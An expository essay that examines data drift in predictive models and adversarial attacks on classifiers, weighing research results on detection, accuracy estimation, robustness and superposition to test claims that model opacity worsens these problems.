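Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution can be split up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome among cases with the same inputs. The main kinds of drift, meaning any change in p(x, y) over time, differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. A bank starts lending to younger customers, who default as often as young customers with the same records always did.
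- Label shift: p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. A disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.
- Concept drift: p(y | x) changes. Customers with the same records as last year's default more often, because interest rates have risen.

Label shift nearly always changes p(y | x) too. For example, a shadow on a scan is more likely to mean disease when the disease is common. Label shift is therefore a restricted form of concept drift. Usage also varies between authors, and Cohen and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in the data that leads to faulty predictions.

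The owner of a model has four tasks when data may be changing: detecting the change, estimating how much it has reduced accuracy, finding its cause and adapting the model. Success at one often helps little with the next.

### Why new inputs alone are not enough

Suppose a model is right for 95% of customers in segment A and 75% in segment B. With 90% of customers in A and 10% in B, its overall accuracy is 93%. If the mix moves to 50/50 and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 85%. The owner can calculate this without waiting for new outcomes, by applying each segment's old accuracy to the new mix.

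Now suppose that outcomes in segment B have also changed, and the model is right for only 50% of those customers. Overall accuracy is then 72.5%. But the customers' records and the model's predictions are exactly the same as in the 85% case.

A method without new outcomes can use only the model, the old labelled data and the new inputs. These are identical in the two cases, so the method must return the same estimate in both. An estimate of 85% would be 12.5 points too high in the second case, and an estimate of 78.75%, halfway between the two true values, would be 6.25 points off in both. The argument applies to any kind of model, so the owner of a network and the owner of a five-line scorecard with the same predictions would be equally unable to tell which case they were in.

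Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data unless the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the change together leave only one possible p(y | x). More unlabelled cases give a more exact picture of the inputs, but they do not show which of the possible relations between inputs and outcomes holds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers meant to include the right one with a chosen frequency.

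The choice of assumption can determine whether the estimate goes up or down. Suppose a clinic's model has one input, a blood test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and predicts illness whenever the test is positive. In the old data, half the patients were ill, so 55% tested positive and the model was right 85% of the time. This month, only 34% test positive.

If the clinic assumes label shift, it can recover the share of ill patients, θ, with a standard correction that *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes:

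θ = (share testing positive − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20

With 20% of patients ill, accuracy is 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 80% = 82%. If the clinic instead assumes covariate shift, a patient who tests positive still has an 82% chance of being ill, and one who tests negative still has an 89% chance of being healthy. The clinic would then estimate that about 35% of patients are ill and that accuracy has risen to 86.5%. The test results fit both assumptions equally well. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that a method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

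A modest number of outcomes is enough to estimate how drift has affected a model's accuracy. With 100 randomly chosen new cases, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is about 4 percentage points, small enough to tell 85% from 72.5% fairly reliably. But outcomes often arrive late. A bank that predicts default within a year has to wait up to a year for complete outcomes, whatever kind of model it uses.

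### Detecting a change

A change in the inputs is much easier to detect than a change in outcomes. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the old and new cases. Such tests work badly on raw images with thousands of pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried ways of compressing the images first. One was to replace each image with the monitored classifier's output for it.

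A network that recognises handwritten digits returns ten probabilities for each image. For each probability, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. Running ten tests raises the risk of a false alarm, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten and counted a detection only if at least one p-value was below 0.005.

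The study applied ten kinds of artificial change to two collections of small images. The table shows how often different tests detected a change for different numbers of new images.

| Test and type of change | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's outputs, all changes | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, all changes | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Second classifier trained to separate old from new, all changes | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
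| Classifier's outputs, slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Classifier's outputs, fewer images of one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Classifier's outputs, distortion and fewer images of one class | 40% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier's own outputs worked best overall for detecting drift. This suits opaque models, because the test needs only the probabilities that the classifier already returns. Rabanser and colleagues point out that firms can turn their existing black-box models into drift detectors.

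The test can miss changes, since many different inputs lead to the same output. Some misses are harmless, such as noise too slight to alter the outputs. It would be worse to miss a shift from easy cases to hard ones, which could happen if the model gave both the same probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues think this very unlikely unless somebody arranges it. Their claim does not cover changes in p(y | x), which no test of this kind can detect because they alter neither the inputs nor the outputs.

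False alarms are the more common problem. A classifier trained on objects photographed from one side lost no accuracy on the same objects photographed from the other side, although a two-sample test correctly detected the change. The test also found a difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as a random split. The sixes in one set lean slightly further to the right, with no effect worth worrying about. With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter. A firm that tests weekly at the 5% level should expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing changes.

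*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on chest X-rays, distinguishes three things an alarm might mean: that the images differ statistically, that the difference affects information the classifier uses, or that performance has worsened by some measure. It warns against treating every significant change as harmful, and against treating steady outputs as proof of safety, because performance may worsen for a subgroup while the overall figures barely change.

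To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to separate old cases from new ones, then asking an expert to label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 new images. But the method relies on new cases looking different from old ones. In the two-segment example, if outcomes in B change after the mix has settled at 50/50, the second classifier has no difference to detect, and the owner would do better to label cases at random.

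Access to a model's internals can reduce the number of pointless alarms. *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (Piano, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors that use the monitored network's internal values with detectors that use an unrelated network. One test used 30,000 synthetic invoices and a network that finds their parts, such as the header and the table. The researchers mixed in invoices with a coloured background or a background picture, and measured each detector's AUC at distinguishing batches with altered invoices from batches without them.

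With 10% of invoices altered, the detector with internal access had an AUC of 0.975 for the colours, against 0.822 for the outside detector. For the pictures, the outside detector did better, with 0.752 against 0.503, and with 30% altered the gap widened to 1.000 against 0.606. But earlier work had found that background pictures hardly affected the network's accuracy, so the detector with internal access was mostly insensitive to a change that did little harm. Piano and colleagues conclude that internal features correlate better with actual loss of performance, although outside detectors also work once more than about a fifth of the inputs are new. The benefit came from access to the internal features and did not require anyone to understand them.

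### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

An owner who is willing to assume covariate shift can use importance weighting. Each old labelled case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and the weighted average of the old results estimates the new accuracy. In the example, cases in A get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and cases in B get 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives the 85% again.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With weights this uneven, 1,000 old cases are worth only (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 360 equally weighted ones, because half the estimate now depends on 100 customers in segment B. If the old data has no customers in some new segment, the weight for that segment would be infinite and the method can't estimate accuracy there. For images or long records nobody knows p(x), so analysts have to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and errors in that classifier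 become errors in the weights. Even with perfect weights, the method gives 85% when the true accuracy is 72.5%, because it assumes that accuracy in B hasn't changed.

Other methods use the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any answer. The simplest one estimates accuracy as the average confidence over the new cases. This works if the model remains well calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes the estimate too high.

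Garg and colleagues propose a different use of confidence, called Average Thresholded Confidence. If the model is right on 93% of held-back old cases, the owner finds the confidence threshold that 7% of those cases fall below. If 15% of new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate on the new data.

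A fourth approach trains two copies of the network and uses the rate at which they disagree as the estimated error rate, so it misses any mistake that both copies make. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The researchers first recalibrated every network's confidence on old data. They used a rough version of importance weighting, which relies only on the network's confidence to tell old cases from new ones.

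| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
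| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence clearly does best, and an error of less than one point would be good enough for most purposes. But in the last two rows, where the classes kept their names but contained subgroups missing from the training data, as if "dog" came to include new breeds, even the best estimate was off by 11 to 18 points. A bank that enters a new market is in a similar position.

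The image results are probably also more favourable than a bank should expect, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog however the photographs change, whereas a customer record that meant "safe" last year may mean "risky" now. Confidence depends only on the model and the input, so if p(y | x) changed and the inputs did not, every estimate in the table would stay the same. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail for some kinds of change. In a toy problem where they could work out the answer, it overestimated accuracy when the one reliable feature came to vary over a narrower range.

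All of these methods use only the probabilities that the model returns, so they work as well on a network with a hundred layers as they would on a logistic regression.

### What opacity adds

Some of the difficulty people attribute to opacity is just arithmetic. Suppose a feature in a logistic regression has a weight of 0.8. If the feature rises by 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.4 and the odds grow by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, so a customer with a predicted risk of 10% moves to about 14%. An analyst can calculate this on paper, and the factor of 1.49 is the same for every customer.

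With a network, the analyst has to run each customer's record twice, once with the feature as it is and once with 0.5 added. The effect differs from customer to customer, but a computer can calculate all of them quickly. So for both kinds of model, the analyst can calculate how any change they can specify affects the outputs. They can't tell from either calculation whether the customer's real risk is now 14%.

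The network's owner has no list of the relations that the predictions depend on. The pneumonia models, which rated asthmatics as low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, show why such a list matters for drift. If a hospital ended that practice, more asthmatics would die, but their records would look the same as before and no detector would raise an alarm. A doctor who had read the rule "asthma lowers risk" would have good reason to distrust it from the day the policy changed, months before there were enough deaths to measure the effect. The hospital could also read the 56 graphs of the later additive model in advance and note beside each one what would have to stay the same for it to remain true.

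The owner of a network could find the same dependence by switching asthma on and off in the records and comparing the predictions, and the new policy is a fairly strong reason to try this. The effect of the drift can then be estimated in the same way for both kinds of model. If asthmatics are 10% of patients and doctors guess that their true risk is now 15% where the model predicts 5%, the model underestimates risk by an average of one percentage point across all patients. Opacity causes harm earlier, when nobody has connected a change in the world with anything in the model. The harm is probably greatest with images, which have no named inputs to switch.

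Readable weights can also expose a weakness to covariate shift. The models 3x₁ and 10x₁ − 7x₂, where x₁ is today's balance and x₂ yesterday's, both give 300 when both balances are 100. If the bank changes how it records balances and x₂ drops to 90, the first model still gives 300 but the second gives 370. Anyone who reads the weights can predict this. With a network, somebody would have to think of testing inputs in which the two balances diverge, which is unlikely if they have always moved together.

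Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest that if the explanations for new cases look unlike those for old ones, the data may have shifted. Comparing explanations could therefore help detect covariate shift. But a method such as SHAP computes its explanation from the model and the inputs, so the same record gets the same explanation before and after interest rates rise, and a change in outcomes alone goes undetected. Heat maps would also not provide a reliable list of the features a model relies on, because they are poor at revealing unknown shortcuts.

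### Finding the cause of a loss

Once outcomes show that accuracy has fallen, the model's owner wants to know why. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to explain the drop. The players are components of the data's distribution, such as p(x) and p(y | x), rather than the usual model features, and the payoff is the change in performance.

In the two-segment example, accuracy fell from 93% to 72.5%, a loss of 20.5 points. If the customer mix changes first, it lowers accuracy by 8 points, and the new outcomes in B then lower it by another 12.5. If the outcomes change first, they lower accuracy by only 2.5 points, because B is still a tenth of the customers, and the change in mix then lowers it by another 18. Averaged over the two orders, the change in mix accounts for 13 points of the loss and the change in outcomes for 7.5.

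To get these figures, the analyst needs the model's accuracy under combinations that never occurred, such as the old mix with the new outcomes. Zhang and colleagues estimate this accuracy by reweighting labelled data. Attributions can also be negative. For example, if a model predicts that y rises by 1.2 for each unit of x, and the true slope moves from 1.0 to 1.2, the drift makes the model more accurate.

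An older method, in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), identifies the sources of changes in the data themselves and does not involve a model. Its results can be very different, because a huge change in a feature the model ignores does not affect accuracy, while a small change in one it depends on can lower accuracy substantially.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model, built from many decision trees, that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to 250 patients in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. The researchers then added older patients to the training data, which reduced the deterioration by 36.6% and worked better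 than retraining on the 250 southern patients or on all the patients together.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had removed many of the older Midwestern patients beforehand to create a substantial change for the method to find. The experiment confirms that the method can identify a cause introduced on purpose and that the result can guide a repair. It also compares two regions rather than two time periods.

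In a second case, with tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in p(x), meaning that the images looked different, and little to a change in p(y | x). This fits earlier findings that adapting a model to new images without new labels helps on this data.

The method needs only the model's error on each case from the model itself, so it works on opaque models. It also needs outcomes from both periods and someone to state which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases, one where the outcome drives the input and one where the input drives the outcome, in which a model's performance drops by exactly the same amount. The correct attribution differs between the two, and in general which one applies cannot be determined from observational data, however much is collected. That knowledge has to come from people who understand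 the field, such as medicine or lending, and reading the model would not provide it.

### Evidence from hospitals and finance

Most of the evidence from practice comes from hospitals, and it concerns how to detect drift more than how much harm drift does. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detectors on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and on artificial changes. Monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect changes in the data, and the detectors' success depended heavily on sample size and on which patients the data covered. The paper argues from this that inputs should be monitored too. A hospital that cares only about accuracy could disagree, since drift that doesn't affect performance may need no response. The case for monitoring inputs is strongest where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain.

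Other hospital tools combine several signals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study that relies on simulation, describes how CheXstray merges technical data about each scan, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of the image into a single drift score. Others use CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. For example, if a model normally errs on 15% of cases, the chart might leave out the first 5 points of any daily excess and trigger an alarm when the total reaches 30 points. If the error rate then rises to 27.5%, the total grows by 7.5 points a day and the alarm comes after about four days. Calculating the error rate this way requires daily outcomes. The study found few recent reports of monitoring in actual operation.

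*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises users to expect drift to degrade their models over time. It recommends re-evaluating models at least once a year, and more often where a failure would endanger patients. With annual reviews and 100 scans a day, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 72.5% on the day after a review would produce more than 4,500 additional errors before the next one.

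There is less evidence from finance. Cohen and colleagues mention fraud models that become less effective as fraudsters change tactics, and hedging strategies that have to change with the market, but they give no measurements of the harm drift caused in either case. The Bank of England experiment on the 2007–08 crisis dealt mainly with how similar the models' explanations and outputs were. None of the medical or financial evidence compares how long people took to notice drift in an opaque model and in a readable one, which is necessary to test the claim about opacity.

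### Airline pricing and the number of parameters

The chapter's most concrete example of drift is the failure in 2020 of airline pricing models trained on flight patterns, fuel costs and customers' behaviour. Cohen and colleagues take the example from a newspaper article and report no error figures.

The failure of booking forecasts in April 2020 is a weak argument against opaque models. A regression with ten weights, fitted to bookings from 2019, would have failed just as badly because the relation it had learned no longer held. The failure was also obvious, since airports were empty. The episode does illustrate the danger of depending on past patterns. The macroeconomic models that analysts turned to instead presumably did better because they depended less on recent bookings.

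Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that a model with excess parameters may need a large change after a small change in the data. This is doubtful if it refers to how far the parameters move. Suppose the model is f(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)·x, whose slope is the sum of k parameters, and the true slope rises by 0.1. A single parameter must move by 0.1, but 100 parameters can each move by 0.001, so that the straight-line distance between the old and new settings is only 0.01. The two-balance model, by contrast, has only two weights, yet a minor change in the data could move them from 3 and 0 to 10 and −7.

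The argument is stronger if it concerns how much new data a firm needs. In ordinary linear regression with p weights, n cases and noise of variance σ², the average variance of the fitted values is σ²·p/n. With 500 cases since the change and σ = 1, the typical error from this source is 0.1 for a model with 5 weights and 0.7 for one with 250. The larger model would need 25,000 cases to match the smaller one, and the market may have changed again by the time they arrive. The formula doesn't carry over directly to networks, because training restrains their weights in ways that make the number of weights a poor guide to this error, but the worry about refitting a flexible model to a short history is sound.

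However, firms don't always have to refit the network, because under label shift they can correct its predictions with one number. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 20%, the prior odds of illness fall from 1 to 0.25, so the clinic multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.25. For a patient with a predicted risk of 80%, the odds fall from 4 to 1, which is a risk of 50%. This correction requires that the network's probabilities were well calibrated before the change and that ill patients still look as they did.

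A model with few parameters is still vulnerable to concept drift if none of them represents what changed. The arbitrage calculations that broke down in 2007–08 had no term for a trading partner's bankruptcy, and adjusting the existing terms would not have added one. The calculations' simplicity may have helped analysts notice the missing term, but that advantage comes more from readability than from having few parameters.

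Cohen and colleagues also consider models that keep learning while in use. They warn that someone has to choose how fast such a model adapts, and that fast adaptation tends to make its performance more volatile. Even a moving average has this problem. Suppose a bank estimates its default rate from the last 1,000 loans, and the true rate jumps from 10% to 20%. After 100 more loans, the estimate is only about 11%. With a window of 100 loans it would be about 20%, but while the true rate stayed at 10%, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points instead of 1, and the bank would keep reacting to changes that had not happened.

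## Adversarial attacks and whether opacity makes them easier

Unlike drift, which changes a model's data without anyone intending it, an attacker can look for the change that does the most harm. People who worry about opacity believe attacks are easier against a model nobody understands.

The main kinds of attack are:

- Adversarial examples: the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model errs. Researchers usually limit the size of the change to some small number ε, and a person would still give the original answer.
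- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, so that the finished model errs in general or on inputs of the attacker's choosing.
- Model extraction: the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to build a copy.

Cohen and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts attacks by whether they damage a model's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The first two kinds of attack damage integrity, and extraction damages confidentiality. The chapter also counts unintended failures as adversarial, but those are not evidence about attackers.

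### An attack on a readable model

Suppose a linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it moves by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

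With ε = 0.01 and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the score moves by 0.5 if the model has 1,000 inputs and by 50 if it has 100,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.16 with 100,000 inputs of equal weight. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to argue against the idea that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are extremely non-linear. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which got 1.6% of test images wrong. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no ink and 1 is full ink, it got 99% wrong. This ε is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily because nearly every original pixel is close to 0 or 1.

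With the same limit on all ten digits, a linear classifier got 99.9% wrong, slightly worse than the more complex neural network's 89.4%. The comparison makes the network look a little more robust than it is, because the researchers' method of choosing the changes is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for a network. A stronger attack would probably have caused more errors in the network.

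The digit model has 784 weights, one per pixel. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than two hours to work through one prediction, so the model is not very readable by Lipton's standard of simulatability. But its owner can print the weights as a picture and calculate exactly how any change to any image would affect the score. Cohen and colleagues say users of networks lack this knowledge of sensitivity, but having it does not stop the attack.

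Goodfellow and colleagues think that critics have unfairly singled out deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Unlike a linear model, a network with enough units can keep its output nearly constant around each training example while still giving different examples different outputs. Ordinary training doesn't require it to do this, however.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

A large number of inputs is not enough to make a model vulnerable. If each of the 100,000 inputs carries a clear signal and a typical score is 500, an attack that moves the score by 50 fails. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the answer has a length just over |score| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.05, ‖w‖ is 5. A case with a score of 2 is then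 only 0.4 from the boundary, a distance the attacker can cover by changing each input by 0.004.

This counts as an attack only if the right answer stays the same. The textbook's simplest condition for this is that the case is further from the true decision boundary than from the model's.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where an accurate model has to rely on weak evidence. One input is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η in one class and −η in the other. With 10,000 of these weak inputs and η = 0.03 (figures chosen here to fit the paper's conditions), a model that averages them is right 99.87% of the time.

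An attacker who can shift each input by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, which cuts the model's accuracy to 0.13%. That shift is far too small to turn the strong input from +1 to −1, so a model that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can avoid this trade-off on their task. If a model errs on a share δ of ordinary cases, its accuracy under attack is at most δ × 0.95/0.05, so a model that is right on 99% of ordinary cases can be right on at most 19% under attack. The proof depends on the data, not the form of the model, so it applies to both readable and opaque models. It is less certain how closely real data resemble the task. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits, where an ordinary linear model gave weight to pixels weakly related to the correct label and a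 robust one ignored them.

### Decision trees and scorecards

A decision tree has a different weakness because its answer can change abruptly at a threshold. If a tree refuses loans above a debt ratio of 0.40, anyone who has read it knows that an applicant at 0.405 could avoid refusal at that threshold by lowering or misreporting the ratio by about 0.005.

Small changes are less useful when an applicant is far from every threshold. Suppose a prediction involves 20 questions about 20 different inputs, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. The attacker can alter the path through the tree only if at least one input lies within 0.01 of its threshold, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Even then, the new path may lead to the same answer, so at most a third of cases are open to this attack. This protection comes from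 using only 20 inputs for each prediction, so the tree would be just as hard to attack if nobody could read it.

A short scorecard benefits in the same way, although a model with few inputs usually gives each one more weight, which offsets some of the advantage. Having few inputs also makes a model easier to read, so readable models may be more robust on average even if readability itself contributes nothing to robustness.

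In practice, the risk depends on how many inputs the attacker can change. Someone who submits an image can change every pixel, while a loan applicant may be able to misstate an income but not six months of repayment records held by the bank.

### Robust networks and readable gradients

Some experiments connect robustness with interpretability. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Each step searches for the small changes to the training inputs that raise the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that a network trained this way had more localised and interpretable weights.

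Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in the gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Displayed as pictures, the gradients of robust networks matched what people see in an image much more closely than those of ordinary networks did. They reason that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them too will tend to use the features people use.

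*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients matched human perception better as networks became more robust, but only up to an intermediate level of robustness. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, excessively robust networks lost accuracy and alignment. A gradient picture is also a kind of heat map, and heat maps are poor at revealing faults that nobody suspects.

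In these experiments, researchers made networks robust and found them easier to interpret, which doesn't show that making a network easier to interpret would make it robust. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists several techniques that do both, such as smoothing a network's explanations or separating its features during training. But these techniques change the network's weights, so the robustness may come from that change rather than from people understanding the network better.

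Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of adversarial examples in 2019. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but do not survive small changes. The weak inputs in the task above are an example. Unlike a shortcut, a non-robust feature can keep working at every hospital or bank that uses the model, until somebody attacks it.

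Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, mention a result from the same work by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images to push a network towards a wrong answer, labelled the images with that answer and used them for training. Training on these apparently mislabelled images still produced correct behaviour on unaltered ones. The alterations, which people could not see, must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

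If this account is right, a network can be both hard to explain and easy to attack because it uses patterns people don't perceive. Even an accurate explanation of such a pattern might mean little to its reader.

### Features that share directions

Recent work looks for the weakness inside the network. A layer with 500 units can represent more than 500 features if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of the units' values. Researchers call this superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. If feature i is active to the degree aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading for feature j is

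aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap.

Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", even though the image contains no cat. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. Small changes add up as they do in the linear model, but here they add up inside the network.

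Superposition also makes a network harder to interpret, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. It could therefore contribute to both opacity and vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability with toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training lowered both. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this would tend to hide the trend rather than create it.

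Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared versions trained to different levels of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal numbers of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. That is plausible, but a network that had discarded information might also be easier to reconstruct.

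In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could recalculate the right answer after every change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it represented the classes as directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlapped and attacks worked. The changes an attack program found were nearly the same as those the researchers predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical direction.

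This experiment is also good evidence that a network can be vulnerable without being opaque. In one example, the vulnerable network maps seven inputs to two dimensions and then to seven classes. Both steps are linear, so anyone can multiply out the weights to get a table of 49 numbers showing how each input affects each class. A person can read that table in a minute.

The overlap explains less in image classifiers. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted the pattern of successful attacks well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so the network must have had other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

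Elimadi tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The result is neat but not very surprising, because a network gains little by keeping features that an attacker can overwrite completely. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and allowed the attacker a change of 10% of the average length of the whole input. At the sparsest setting, this limit was roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take.

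Other results contradict the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in a layer from how evenly its activity is spread. Four features count as four if they are equally active, but as about 2.6 if one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each. Adversarial training increased the number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes, so their result may just reflect the drop in features on harder tasks.

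There is little evidence that opacity itself makes a model easier to attack. Explaining a trained network doesn't stop any attack that worked before. Robust training can make a network somewhat more readable, but this is an effect of robustness on readability. Weak patterns, superposition and large numbers of inputs can each produce both opacity and vulnerability. A readable model is likely to be more robust than the network it replaces only if it also lacks these traits.

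### Guarantees without understanding

Owners can get a mathematical guarantee of robustness for a network they don't understand, for example through randomized smoothing. Gorton and Lewis cite 2019 work on this method by Jeremy Cohen (not the Cohen of the finance chapter), Rosenfeld and Kolter. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, has the network classify them all and returns the most frequent answer.

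Suppose the most frequent answer has a probability of at least pA under this noise and every other answer has at most pB. Then no change to the input with a total length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which the Black–Scholes formula writes as N. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

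The guarantee holds because moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds largely overlap if r is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of the leading answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50% at r = 0.64, so the leading answer stays ahead at any shorter distance. The worst case occurs when the boundary between the two answers is straight, as in a linear classifier. The owner needs only the network's answers, and the argument applies to any classifier.

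The certificate does not cover every change that is too small for people to see. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a change of length 0.64, the certified radius, is spread evenly over them, each number changes by about 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues made an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its numbers by about one such step, which people cannot see. In an image of this size, that change has a length of about 1.5, more than twice the certified radius.

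A larger σ would extend the radius, but the extra noise also makes the network err more often. The owner also has to estimate pA from a limited number of noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer to all 1,000 copies, the owner can be 95% confident that pA is above 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.4 for σ = 0.5. If it gives the same answer to all 100,000 copies, the radius is still about 2.0.

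The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that change the input by more than R in total, including many obvious ones. Altering a 20-by-20-pixel patch by 0.5 in each colour produces a change of length about 17. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by a lot, and Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. The certificate doesn't cover poisoning or extraction either.

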